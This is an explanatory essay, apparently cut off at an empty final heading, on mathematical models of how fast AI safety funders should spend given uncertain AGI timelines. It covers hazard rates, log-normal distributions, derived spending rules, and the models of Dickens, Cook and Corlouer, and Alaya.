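# How fast should AI safety funders spend? Formal models of spending schedules when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain

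## What decision do these models describe?

Philanthropic funders who want advanced AI to go well have to decide how much of their money to spend this year and how much to keep invested for later. Since about 2020, a few researchers have built mathematical models of this choice. In these models, the best choice depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which nobody knows. AGI is, loosely, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people can. Before it arrives, money can pay for safety research, influence over AI developers, or training for people who will do such work. Once it arrives, the models treat the earlier spending as having either been enough or failed.

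In the simplest version, one funder holds a fixed sum, say $100 million, and chooses each year between spending and investing. If AGI arrives in year four, the money budgeted for year five buys no safety. But money spent right away earns no investment growth, and grantmakers five years from now will know more about what AGI looks like and which projects worked. Suppose the funder sets aside $10 million for ten years and thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving first. At 5% annual growth, the money becomes $16.3 million, of which on average only $8.1 million reaches safety work in time. At 20% growth, it becomes $62 million, and waiting looks much better.

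Real cases are messier, since early grants can compound too, for instance when a grant trains a researcher who goes on to train others. Most people would still guess that a nearer deadline calls for faster spending, and that guess may well be right. But the answer mixes exponential growth, a shrinking chance of being in time and diminishing returns to research, and unaided intuition handles such mixtures badly. This was the reason for building a model in Dickens (2021), *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*

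The literature is small, and much of it comes from the effective altruism community, which tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020) compares several simple models. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2020) treats a movement that must divide its resources between growth and direct work. *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction* (Alaya, 2021) summarises a master's thesis about a philanthropist who pays to lower a continuing risk of extinction. The most detailed model, with around 40 adjustable inputs, is in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which followed Dickens's 2021 model. Two shorter pieces appeared this year. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) is a research note on how much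 good a given effort does if AGI arrives early or late, and *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) is a calculation for one donor's own fund.

### The deadline as a probability distribution

A timeline distribution, p(t), gives the probability that a funder assigns to AGI arriving in each future year t. Suppose a funder assigns 10% to next year, 20% to the year after, 14% to the third year, and the remaining 56% to later years. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of year t. After two years, it is 100% − 10% − 20% = 70%. The hazard rate, h, is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before then. In the third year, it is 14% divided by 70%, or 20%.

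The terms come from insurance and engineering, where they describe ships, policyholders and machine parts. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which holds for one instant and may change in the next. The rate covers only units that have not yet failed. An engineer can estimate it by watching a thousand pumps fail, but AGI arrives only once, so here all these numbers express a degree of belief, and two well-informed funders can hold quite different ones.

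The median of a timeline distribution is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. In February 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had a lower quartile of 2029 and a median of 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The early tail is the part of the distribution well before the median, and the late tail is the part well after it. The median alone doesn't determine how much probability is in either tail. Someone with a median of 2033 might put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 2% or at 20%, and that difference should presumably affect next year's budget.

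Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that all of them expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive, more likely than not, in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development down by much. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean review of AGI forecasts, reports that an expert panel the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in the spring gave a median of 2050 for AGI. Part of that gap comes from definitions. Lifland and colleagues mean the point at which an AI company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human ones. The panel's AGI must outdo the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. To use either forecast in these models, a funder has to translate it into the date after which safety spending no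 longer helps.

### Constant hazard and the log-normal

The simplest assumption about the deadline is that the hazard rate never changes. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, the only one with this property, and the survival probability is

S(t) = e^(−ht).

NIST's *Exponential* gives the median as 0.693/h, so a hazard of 10% a year puts the median arrival of AGI about 7 years away. If ten years pass without AGI, the median will still be about another 7 years away, because the hazard rate doesn't depend on how much time has passed.

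Most of the numerical models use a log-normal distribution instead. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the distribution is symmetrical in ratios. For example, AGI is as likely to take less than half the median time as more than twice it. Dickens chose this distribution in 2021 because it allows for large mistakes. With a median of 30 years, a constant hazard gives about one chance in a thousand that AGI takes more than 300 years. A log-normal with the same median can raise that chance to 5% if the funder sets a wide enough spread. With that spread, the chance of a wait beyond 3,000 years is about one in 2,000. A Pareto distribution would give such waits more weight because its late tail shrinks even more slowly.

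*On the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution* (Sweet, 1990) argued that the hazard rate of a log-normal always starts at zero, rises to a maximum and then falls very slowly back towards zero, and that some published plots of it were wrong or misleading. The table compares a constant hazard of 10% with the hazard rate of a log-normal with a median of 7 years and a 68% chance that AGI arrives between 3.5 and 14 years from now.

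| Years from now | Survival probability, constant hazard | Survival probability, log-normal | Hazard rate, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | over 99% | 1% |
| 3 | 74% | 89% | 10% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 14 | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| 28 | 6% | 2% | 12% |

The constant-hazard and log-normal distributions have the same median arrival time but differ in most other ways. AGI has a 26% chance of arriving within three years under the constant hazard and 11% under the log-normal. The log-normal hazard peaks at about 17% a year around year nine. Once it starts falling, each further year without AGI makes the expected remaining wait longer.

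The initial period of low hazard is shorter when the distribution is wider. A log-normal fitted to the two Metaculus dates from February, roughly 3 and 7 years ahead, is much wider than the one in the table. Its hazard reaches 10% by the end of the first year and peaks near 11.5% around the second. A narrow log-normal gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the next year or two, whether or not the funder believes that.

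Cook and Corlouer ask the user for two dates with their probabilities and fit a log-normal distribution to them. They point out that different pairs of dates from the same forecast give different distributions. In October 2022, for example, the Metaculus quartiles were 2030, 2040 and 2072. A log-normal fitted to the first two keeps the median at 2040 but puts the upper quartile near 2062 instead of 2072. Fitting to the last two gives the same median but puts the lower quartile near 2028 instead of 2030.

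### Growth, discounting and diminishing returns

The return, r, is the yearly growth rate of unspent capital. At r = 5%, $100 million becomes $105 million in a year. Dickens generally assumes 5% after inflation. Cook and Corlouer start at 20%, falling to 8.5% over the next ten years, because they count growth in the whole community's funds, including money from new donors as well as investment gains.

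The discount rate, d, is the rate at which the value of success falls with each year of delay. Later success is worth less mostly because another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a war, could happen first and make the safety work useless. Cook and Corlouer set d at 2% a year. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the discount factor is e^(−0.02 × 78) = 0.21, so a success in 2100 is worth 21% as much as one in 2022.

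The returns exponent, η (eta), describes how quickly returns diminish as more money is spent in a single year. Spending x in a year yields x^η units of progress, where η is between 0 and 1 and a lower η means faster diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer use η = 0.3 for research, which is a guess, and give a range of 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, doubling a year's spending multiplies that year's progress by about 1.23 (2^0.3), and spending ten times as much roughly doubles it. The most productive fifth of the year's spending produces about 60% of the progress.

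Diminishing returns within each year are a strong reason to spread spending over several years. With η = 0.3, spending $10 million in each of two years buys 1.6 times as much progress as spending $20 million in one year. A funder will therefore usually spend something now, even if they are quite sure that money grows faster than the deadline approaches, and will usually save something even if they fear AGI will arrive next year.

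### What a model has to specify

To get a spending plan from these quantities, the modeller must also specify what money buys. In Dickens's 2021 model, money buys safety research instantly and at any scale, and the research accumulates. Cook and Corlouer split spending between research and influence over AI developers, both of which can lose value over time. In Alaya's model, spending lowers the risk of extinction only at the moment it occurs. Alaya thinks this probably biases the results towards later giving, compared with a more realistic model.

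The models also differ in how they treat success. Dickens's 2021 model assumes that some unknown amount of research is enough to make AGI safe, and that falling short means extinction. Cook and Corlouer use preparedness, a single measure of how ready the world is if AGI arrives at a given time. The probability of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps most when the world is neither hopelessly unready nor almost safe. The user decides what counts as success, which could be that AGI causes no existential catastrophe or, more demandingly, that it shares human values.

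With these choices made, the funder's aim fits on one line:

U = Σ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt),

where the sum runs over all future years and Q(t) is the probability of success if AGI arrives in year t. Spending faster raises Q in the early years and, because it uses up money that would have grown, tends to lower Q in the late ones. The timeline distribution supplies the weights.

A third thing to settle is the value of money left over when AGI arrives. The formula gives it none, though Cook and Corlouer note that some funders may want money afterwards. Dickens's 2026 calculation also treats money as worthless from that point on. In the 2021 model, by contrast, if AGI turns out safe, the funder gains the logarithm of whatever capital remains, so going from $100 million to $200 million is worth as much as going from $200 million to $400 million. An earlier draft of that model had no such term, and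 the best plan under it spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, as one would expect when the only reason to save money is to spend it on safety later.

The models differ in who the funder is. In Dickens's 2021 model and in Cook and Corlouer's, a single decision-maker controls all the money for AI safety. The 2026 calculation is for one person with a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money already committed to charity.

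### Spending rates and spending schedules

Each model produces a spending schedule, a plan of how much to spend in each future year until AGI arrives. Each entry in the schedule is a spending rate, the share of remaining capital that the funder spends that year. Two schedules can start at the same rate and then diverge, with one rising towards the median arrival date and the other falling. In a model that maximises expected success, news about AI progress or the funder's investments is a reason to depart from the schedule, but the passing of time alone is not, because every entry already assumes that AGI has not arrived.

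Published rates also have different denominators. Dickens's 2026 essay illustrates its method with a donor who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. The donor would give 20% of the starting sum each year for a five-year deadline and 10% for a ten-year deadline. Putting half the money behind each plan means giving 15% of the starting sum a year for five years, then 5% a year for five more if AGI has still not arrived. As a share of the remaining money, ignoring investment growth, the same plan's spending rises from 15% in year one to 37.5% in year five, drops to 20% in year six and reaches 100% in year ten. Alaya uses "spending rate" to mean the amount spent per unit of time, which can rise forever even if the share of capital spent does not.

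## How does an uncertain deadline set the spending rate in the simplest case?

If the problem is simple enough, a funder can work out the best spending schedule by hand. The illustrative example here has one funder, one kind of spending and a payoff that rises in proportion to progress. Since the 1960s, economists have used the same mathematics to study how people should spend their savings when they don't know how long they will live.

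The funder starts with capital M, which grows at the return r and shrinks with yearly spending x:

M′ = rM − x,

where M′ is the rate at which M changes. Spending x(t) in year t adds x(t)^η units of progress, and progress accumulates without going out of date. When AGI arrives, the payoff is proportional to total progress, so each unit adds the same amount to the chance of success. Leftover money is worth nothing. The model by Cook and Corlouer reduces to almost exactly this system if the user turns off most of its features, except that it keeps an S-shaped payoff.

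### Deriving the rule

A unit of progress from year t helps only if AGI arrives after year t, which has probability S(t). The expected payoff is therefore proportional to

∫ S(t) × x(t)^η dt,

where the integral runs over all future years. The funder wants the spending schedule that makes this as large as possible without running out of money.

Under the best schedule, moving a dollar from one year to another can't help. An extra dollar in year t produces η × x(t)^(η−1) units of progress, which arrive in time with probability S(t). But a dollar that the funder holds back today becomes e^(rt) dollars by year t. So the best schedule keeps

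S(t) × e^(rt) × η × x(t)^(η−1)

at the same value in every year. Solving for x(t) gives

x(t) ∝ (S(t) × e^(rt))^(1/(1−η)).

S(t) shrinks at the hazard rate h and e^(rt) grows at the return r, so yearly spending grows at the rate

(r − h)/(1 − η).

Spending rises while the return r exceeds the hazard rate h, and falls once h is higher. The returns exponent η affects only how fast spending rises or falls. With η = 0.3, each percentage point of difference between r and h changes spending by about 1.4% a year.

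Under the log-normal distribution tabulated earlier, which has a median of 7 years, the hazard rate passes 5% a little before the end of year two. With a 5% return, yearly spending rises by about 10% up to that point and then falls, to 61% of its starting level by year 7 and 20% by year 14. With a 20% return, spending keeps rising for as long as AGI has not arrived, because the hazard rate never reaches 20%.

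The growth formula uses only the current hazard rate, but this year's spending depends on the whole timeline distribution, because the funder has to divide the money among all the years that might come before AGI.

### What share of capital to spend

If the hazard rate is constant, spending grows at a constant rate g = (r − h)/(1 − η), which may be negative. The schedule has to cost exactly as much as the funder has. In today's money, spending in year t costs x(0) × e^(gt) × e^(−rt), and adding this up over all years gives x(0)/(r − g). Setting that equal to the starting capital M(0) gives x(0)/M(0) = r − g, or

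spending rate = (h − ηr)/(1 − η).

The spending rate stays the same every year, so capital also grows or shrinks at the rate g. The table uses η = 0.3.

| Hazard rate | Median wait for AGI | Return | Spending rate | Yearly growth of spending | Capital left if AGI arrives at the median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 24 years | 5% | 2% | +3% | 206% of starting sum |
| 10% | 7 years | 5% | 12% | −7% | 61% |
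| 20% | 3.5 years | 5% | 26% | −21% | 48% |
| 10% | 7 years | 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 7 years | 20% | 6% | +14% | 269% |

These are continuous rates, like continuously compounded interest. A spending rate of 26% uses about 24% of the opening balance over twelve months, because the balance shrinks during the year.

The last column shows that with a hazard rate of 10% and a return of 5%, a funder who follows the best schedule will still have 61% of the starting sum if AGI arrives at the median date, and that money will then be worth nothing. The best schedule keeps this much in reserve because there is a 50% chance that AGI takes longer, and because spending the whole budget in the first seven years would run into diminishing returns.

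The hazard rate of 2.9% in the first row corresponds to the expert panel's median of 2050, which Lee reports. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher much sooner, in 2027. If a funder treats that as the deadline and puts the median one year away, the hazard rate is 69%. The formula then gives a spending rate of 97%, which leaves about 40% of the capital after twelve months. With the same return and the same η, the panel's median implies spending only 2% a year.

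The hazard rate also affects the spending rate more than the return does. With η = 0.3, raising the hazard rate by one percentage point raises the spending rate by 1.4 points, while raising the return by one point lowers it by 0.4. A higher return makes waiting more attractive, which by itself would lower the spending rate by 1.4 points, but it also makes the funder richer, which raises the rate by one point. Economists call these the substitution and income effects, and *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility*, a set of notes from Johns Hopkins University, separates them in the same way for a household.

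A discount rate d adds to the hazard rate here because both reduce the value of later spending in the same way, so the spending rate becomes (h + d − ηr)/(1 − η). Cook and Corlouer's 2% discount rate would raise the 12% spending rate in the second row to 15%.

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the same formula for philanthropists in general and credits the original 1928 result to the economist Frank Ramsey. It uses different notation, and its η corresponds to 1 − η here.

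### Spending only the investment income

When h = r, the spending rate equals r for every value of η. The funder spends the investment income each year and leaves the capital untouched. Cook and Corlouer call this policy the "default" strategy and use it as one of their benchmarks. In the simple model, it is the best policy only for a funder whose hazard rate, plus any discount rate, equals the return. With a 5% return and no discounting, this corresponds to a median wait for AGI of about 14 years. A funder who expects AGI sooner should draw down capital.

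### When waiting always looks better

The formula gives zero when h = ηr, and a negative number when h is lower still. Neither is a usable spending rate. To see what has gone wrong, take any schedule and delay all of it by T years. The capital is then e^(rT) times as large, so each year's spending produces e^(ηrT) times as much progress. But the chance that AGI leaves enough time is only e^(−hT) times what it was. The delay therefore multiplies the expected payoff by

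e^((ηr − h)T).

If ηr is greater than h, starting to spend later always gives a better result, so the model has no best schedule. If ηr equals h, delay makes no difference, but a lower positive spending rate always beats a higher one. Since a rate of zero achieves nothing, there is no best schedule in this case either.

Economists know this problem well. In *An elementary approach to the Merton problem*, Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2020) study an investor choosing how much to consume and how much to put into a risky asset. Their version of the formula is the same as the one above when there is no risky asset. They prove that consuming a constant share of wealth is optimal whenever the formula gives a positive number. When the number is zero or negative, they call the problem "ill-posed", and for an investor with this funder's kind of diminishing returns, the achievable payoff has no upper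 limit. In the Johns Hopkins notes, the equivalent condition for a solution is that the consumer wants spending to grow at a rate lower than the interest rate.

With η = 0.3 and a 5% return, the problem appears at a hazard rate of 1.5% or less, which means a median wait of at least 46 years. With a 20% return, it appears at 6% or less, which means a median wait of about 12 years or more. A funder who accepts the panel's 2050 median and expects 20% growth forever would get no answer. No fund can grow that fast forever, so the missing answer comes from an impossible assumption and isn't a good reason to wait.

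A log-normal distribution has the same problem at any positive return, because its hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. For the distribution with a median of 7 years, the hazard rate drops below 1.5% only after more than six centuries, but the integral extends past that point. The modeller can fix this with an end date, a discount rate above ηr or a cap on the payoff. Cook and Corlouer compute their schedules only up to 2100.

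### Saving under an uncertain lifetime

The funder's problem is nearly the same as that of a retiree who lives on savings. AGI corresponds to death, the hazard rate to the mortality rate, and progress to the satisfaction the retiree gets from spending. Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) brought uncertain lifetimes into the economic theory of saving. Until then, economists had usually assumed that people know when they will die.

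*Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) restates the result that a retiree who may not live to enjoy later spending should add the mortality rate to their discount rate. Its formula for the retiree's yearly spending is the funder's rule with a discount rate included and 1 − η written as γ, which measures how strongly a person dislikes uneven spending.

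Their worked example has a 65-year-old with $100 of savings, a 2.5% return and a 2.5% discount rate. With γ = 4, the retiree should spend $4.61 a year at 65, $4.44 at 75, $3.59 at 90 and $2.18 at 100. Spending falls slowly, even though the chance of reaching 90 is only 37%. A funder with η = 0.3, and therefore γ = 0.7, would cut spending much faster. With the same survival probabilities, return and discount rate, its spending after 25 years would be 24% of the starting level, compared with 78% for the retiree. The retiree has to eat every year, and a year with no spending is infinitely bad when γ is above 1. For the funder, a year with no safety grants only adds no progress, so it can concentrate spending in the years most likely to matter.

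Yaari's result also depends on whether the retiree can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life and leaves the capital with the insurer when the buyer dies. If the annuity is fairly priced, surviving buyers earn the ordinary return, r, plus the hazard rate of death, h. The hazard rate then cancels out of the growth formula, because (r + h) − h = r. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* explains, in discussing one of Yaari's cases, that an uncertain lifetime is then no longer a reason to spend early.

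A funder would need a contract that pays an extra return of h each year until AGI arrives and then hands the capital to the other party. At a hazard rate of 10% and an ordinary return of 5%, the funder would earn 15%. The best spending rate would fall from 12% to 8%, and spending would grow by 7% a year instead of shrinking by 7%. Such a contract seems hard to arrange, because the other party would have to want money after AGI arrives and believe that courts would still enforce the contract.

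Huang and colleagues also consider a mortality rate that changes unpredictably and a retiree who can react. This is closer to a funder's situation, since news about AI keeps changing the odds. They compare two people with the same survival probabilities today, only one of whom will learn more later. If γ is below 1, as it is for any funder with η between 0 and 1, the person who will learn more should start by spending the same or less, because savings are more useful to someone who can adjust to news. The effect was fairly small in their numerical experiments, but those used human mortality rates, which are much better known than the arrival date of AGI.

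### Which assumptions carry the result

Research goes out of date, although the simplest case assumes it doesn't. Cook and Corlouer guess that it loses about 3% of its value a year. If the hazard rate h is constant, this decay multiplies the expected value of every year's research by the same factor, h/(h + 0.03), so the best schedule doesn't change. At a hazard rate of 10%, the funder gets 77% as much value from each year's work. If the hazard rate is going to rise, decay is a reason to wait, because research bought shortly before AGI has less time to go out of date.

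The assumption that payoff is proportional to progress matters much more. It is why a funder with $1 million and a funder with $1 billion should spend the same share of their capital. It also means that the thousandth unit of progress is worth as much as the first, which can't hold at every level of progress if the payoff is a probability.

With an S-shaped payoff, the survival probability S(t) in the rule for x(t) gives way to

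W(t) = ∫ p(s) × slope(s) ds,

where the integral runs over arrival dates s after year t, and slope(s) is the steepness of the success curve at the level of preparedness the world will have reached by then. If the world is hopelessly unready for the next five years whatever the funder does, an arrival in those years gets almost no weight, and the funder saves. If the funder can reach the steep part of the curve soon, early arrivals get a lot of weight. If the world will be almost safe by 2040 anyway, later arrivals get little.

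This makes the spending rate depend on the size of the budget. Cook and Corlouer assume a budget of $4 billion, and find that a funder with ten times that amount should spend at a much higher rate than one with a tenth of it. The richer funder can reach the steep part of the curve quickly, while the poorer one saves up to reach it later. Their estimates of expected success follow the same curve. Going from a tenth of the assumed budget to all of it raises expected success from 0.09 to 0.32, a factor of 3.4, and another tenfold increase raises it to 0.67, a factor of 2.1. In the simple model, every tenfold increase in money would multiply the payoff by 2.0 (10^0.3). The comparison is rough because their full model also includes spending on influence and some chance of success without further spending.

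An S-shaped payoff also rules out waiting forever, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%. Past some point, further growth of the fund adds almost nothing to that chance, while each year of delay still risks AGI arriving before the money is spent.

The simple rule also assumes that one funder pays for the whole field. Returns diminish with the field's total spending in a given year, which a small donor's grants barely change. A small donor therefore has much less reason to spread money over time and more reason to look for years when others are spending too little.

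Finally, the result depends on money being worthless once AGI arrives. If money keeps some value, a higher hazard rate also gives funders a reason to save. The closest parallel is a retiree who wants to leave something to heirs. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) includes the chance of survival in the discount factor, as Yaari's model does, and uses the chance of death to weight the value of leftover wealth. If the marginal value of leftover wealth falls more slowly than that of spending, the share of wealth that the retiree spends shrinks towards zero as wealth grows. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that don't know when AI will start to displace human labour. They will still need their wealth afterwards, so an approaching date can be a reason to save more.

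## What do the small numerical models recommend?

Three small models each change part of the simplest case, and the recommended spending differs widely between them. In the first, a funder with little money should spend nothing and let the fund grow. In the second, spending never goes above 5% of capital a year. In the third, a donor gives away about 20% of the starting sum in the first year.

### Waiting until the fund is large enough

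Alaya's thesis, summarised in *Optimal Allocation of Spending on Existential Risk Reduction*, models a philanthropist who lives forever and wants humanity to last as long as possible on average. Humanity faces a risk of extinction that never goes away, and the model has no AGI date. At every moment, the philanthropist can spend money to lower the extinction rate or invest it at a fixed, riskless return. The rate stays lower only while she keeps spending. Cook and Corlouer list the thesis among the extensions of earlier work on the "patient philanthropist", a donor with a low discount rate who invests now to spend more later.

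Alaya analyses the problem with a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a standard tool for decisions that continue through time. For each size of the fund, the equation compares what a dollar would achieve if spent today with what it would add to the future if the philanthropist kept it. If the fund is below a certain size, the best choice is to spend nothing and let it grow at the full interest rate until it reaches that size, when spending starts.

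Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% a year, $1 billion of spending halves the risk for one year, and a philanthropist has $10 million. If she spends it all now, she lowers this year's risk by 0.007 percentage points. If she waits 50 years at a 5% return, she has $115 million, enough to lower one year's risk by 0.076 percentage points, about 11 times as much. Humanity has a 61% chance of surviving those 50 years, so the expected reduction from waiting is still nearly seven times as large.

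While her fund is too small to run into diminishing returns, each year of waiting gains her roughly 4%, the 5% return less the 1% risk. After 100 years she has $1.3 billion, and spending it all in one year would cut that year's risk by 60%. Waiting another 50 years would multiply the money by more than 11, but it couldn't double the cut in one year's risk, because the risk can't fall below zero. By that stage she does better to spend some of the money every year.

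The threshold depends on how much the first dollar of the year achieves. In the simplest case, the first few dollars are enormously productive, so a funder with any money spends some of it each year, provided a best schedule exists. In the example above, the first dollar achieves only slightly more than the millionth. That seems closer to a small donor's position in a field where others already fund the best projects.

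Above the threshold, yearly spending rises, and Alaya proves that it approaches a straight line. Alaya also conjectures that the fund eventually grows by a fixed amount each year. If so, its investment income keeps rising, and nearly all the extra income goes into spending. The spending rate, as a share of capital, then approaches the rate of return, for example 5% a year.

Alaya thinks the model's most important limitation is that spending has only a short-lived effect. But in the example, a small fund would gain from waiting even if its effects were permanent, because a permanent reduction in risk would be worth about a hundred times as much as a one-year reduction whether the philanthropist paid for it now or in 50 years. For a funder worried about AGI, the bigger problem is that the danger in the model never ends. A commenter on the summary asked what would happen if the risk peaked during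 a "time of perils" and then declined. If the danger ended after 50 years, the $115 million would arrive too late to have any effect.

### One decision per decade

Dickens also started with models of continuing risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), the forum version of his essay on the urgency of safety work, he recalls spending about 200 hours on them without finding even approximate solutions. A year later he modeled a single dangerous event at an unknown date instead, and had a working program within an hour.

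The event is the arrival of AGI. All safety donors act as one, and at the start of each decade they choose what share of their capital to spend on research. The rest grows for ten years. The plan covers two centuries, so the donors make 20 decisions. Yearly decisions would have given the optimisation software too many variables to handle.

Nobody in the model knows how much research will be enough. The funder puts one log-normal distribution on the amount of spending needed to make AGI safe and another on the date. Each distribution has a median and a spread, and together with the starting capital and the return these make six inputs. The program looks for the 20 shares that maximise

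U = Σ p(k) × F(R(k)) × ln M(k),

where p(k) is the probability that AGI arrives in decade k, R(k) is total research spending up to then, F(R) is the probability that this much is enough, and M(k) is the capital left over. If the research falls short, everyone dies and the payoff is zero.

At the time, the research group AI Impacts' review of expert surveys suggested a median arrival date for AGI of about 2050. With that median, spending peaks at around 30% of capital per decade, which Dickens converts to 3% a year. The funder spends nothing in decades when AGI is very unlikely, reaches the peak within a few decades of the median date, and cuts back afterwards if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is 100 years away, the funder spends nothing for the first 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If it is ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year later.

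These yearly figures slightly understate the spending rates, because dividing by ten ignores how the capital shrinks during the decade. Leaving investment growth aside, a funder has to spend about 3.5% of the remaining capital each year to use up 30% of a fund in ten years. If the 5% figure means spending half the capital over the decade, the yearly rate is 6.7%.

Dickens's answer to whether short timelines call for faster spending was "Yes. Maybe. If this model is correct. Which it's not." In the comments, he also tried a version of the model with labour in place of money. He guessed there that the best spending rate was more likely than not higher than the rate at which longtermists (people who give priority to the long-run future) were spending in 2021. He expected their spending to rise anyway, as the field's capacity grew and donors' assets became easier to sell.

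### What the leftover money does

The earlier draft of the model recommended much faster spending because its funder placed no value on leftover money and sought only to minimise the chance of extinction. With short timelines and low returns, the best plan was to spend a little each decade and then spend the rest all at once, usually in the decade of highest risk or just before it. In the model, money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a sudden burst of spending wastes nothing. With long timelines or high returns, the funder always kept some money for later.

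In the published version, the funder also wants to be rich after a good outcome, and will accept some extra risk of extinction in exchange. Suppose the funder can end up with either $100 million and an 80% chance of safe AGI, or $200 million and a lower chance. The natural logarithms of the two sums are 18.4 and 19.1, so the funder would choose the $200 million as long as the chance of safe AGI stayed above 77%, accepting up to three percentage points of extra extinction risk.

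William Kiely, a commenter on the post, thought this was the wrong aim for an altruist. He argued that if friendly AGI can prevent later catastrophes, it secures a future so vast that a funder's leftover capital barely changes its value. He concluded that the funder should maximise the chance of reaching that future, as the draft did. Dickens replied that he had no well-formed view of the world after AGI. He preferred the new version because it gives a stronger result, even if it isn't more accurate. In that version, short timelines speed up spending even when money has another use.

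It is a fair defence of the direction of the result, but the size of the spending rate is less well supported. The formula's answer depends on the unit of money. If the same funder counts in millions of dollars, the two logarithms become 4.6 and 5.3, and the funder would accept a chance of safety as low as 70%. This happens because the formula gives extinction a score of zero, the same score it gives to having one unit of money, whether that unit is a dollar or a million dollars.

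The model's ten-year steps matter more now than they did in 2021. They are probably short enough for the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose median date for AGI is 2050 according to Lee. But if a funder takes the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues as the deadline, most of the probability falls within the first step, and the funder can't use the model to decide how to split spending between this year and next.

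### Equal gifts over an unknown number of years

The 2026 calculation by Dickens is for his own donor-advised fund, which holds money he made at a tech startup and may account for most of what he will ever give. If he knew the date of AGI, he would give the same amount every year until then. Since he doesn't, he divides the fund into one pot for each possible arrival year, in proportion to its probability. The pot for year t pays out in t equal parts, so the gift in year T, as a share of the starting sum, is

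Σ p(t)/t, summed over all t ≥ T.

Each pot is empty by its deadline, so the gifts add up to 100%. In his example with two equally likely dates, five and ten years away, the annual gift is 0.5/5 + 0.5/10 = 15% for the first five years and 0.5/10 = 5% for the next five.

The first gift is the average of 1/t, which gives near dates extra weight. In the example, a funder who planned for the average wait of 7.5 years would start at 13% instead of 15%. With a median of 7 years, Dickens calculates a first gift of around 20% for both his log-normal and Pareto distributions. With the log-normal tabulated earlier, which also has a median of 7 years, the rule starts at 16% and has paid out 79% of the starting sum by year seven. Each gift in the first ten years is between 16% and 22% of the money remaining.

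Dickens assumes, without deriving it, that equal gifts are best when AGI's arrival date is known. He reasons that early gifts can have compounding effects while late gifts benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more. But that uncertainty doesn't by itself favour equal gifts. A donor who thought the two effects cancelled out would be just as happy to give everything in one year, unless returns diminish within the year. They do for a large funder, but hardly at all for one person, whose donations barely change how much the field spends.

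Even so, the rule is close to one that a funder can derive. With no investment return and η = 0.3, the formula from the simplest case makes yearly spending proportional to S(t)^(1/0.7). In the example, the survival probability is 1 for the first five years and 0.5 for the next five, so yearly spending in the second five years should be 37% of that in the first five. The best schedule is therefore 14.6% a year followed by 5.4% a year, almost the same as 15% and 5%.

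The rule leaves out investment returns. Dickens thinks the 5% annual return he usually assumes would make little difference over such a short period, though one commenter on the post expected AI investments to return far more. Dickens also considered modeling a gradual arrival of AGI and a mixture of several timeline distributions, but decided that neither was worth the extra complexity.

### Recalculating every year

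Dickens advises recalculating before each gift, because the donor will have learned something, if only that AGI hasn't arrived yet. But recalculating can raise spending above the original plan even if the odds haven't changed. Suppose a year passes in his example with no news. The donor has 85% of the starting sum left, and the two possible dates are now four and nine years away, still with equal odds. The rule now gives 0.5/4 + 0.5/9 = 18.1% of the remaining money, which is 15.3% of the starting sum, compared with 15% in the original plan. The gap widens as the first date gets closer.

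| Year | Original plan, share of starting sum | Recalculated every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 15% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 15% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 15% | 21.3% |
| 6 to 10 | 5% a year | 3.0% a year |

The drift occurs because the donor splits the remaining money equally between the two pots at every recalculation. After the first year, the five-year pot holds 40% of the starting sum and the ten-year pot holds 45%. Recalculating puts 42.5% in each, which moves money from the later deadline to the earlier one. This happens every year until year five. If AGI has not arrived by then, the donor has 15% of the starting sum for the next five years, instead of the 25% that the original plan would have left.

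A schedule that maximises expected progress doesn't drift like this. A funder who starts at 14.6% and solves the problem again after a year without news will get 14.6% again. The drift makes little practical difference, at least in this example. With η = 0.3 and no investment return, the donor who recalculates gets about 1% less expected progress than the one who keeps to the original plan.

### The same median, different spending rates

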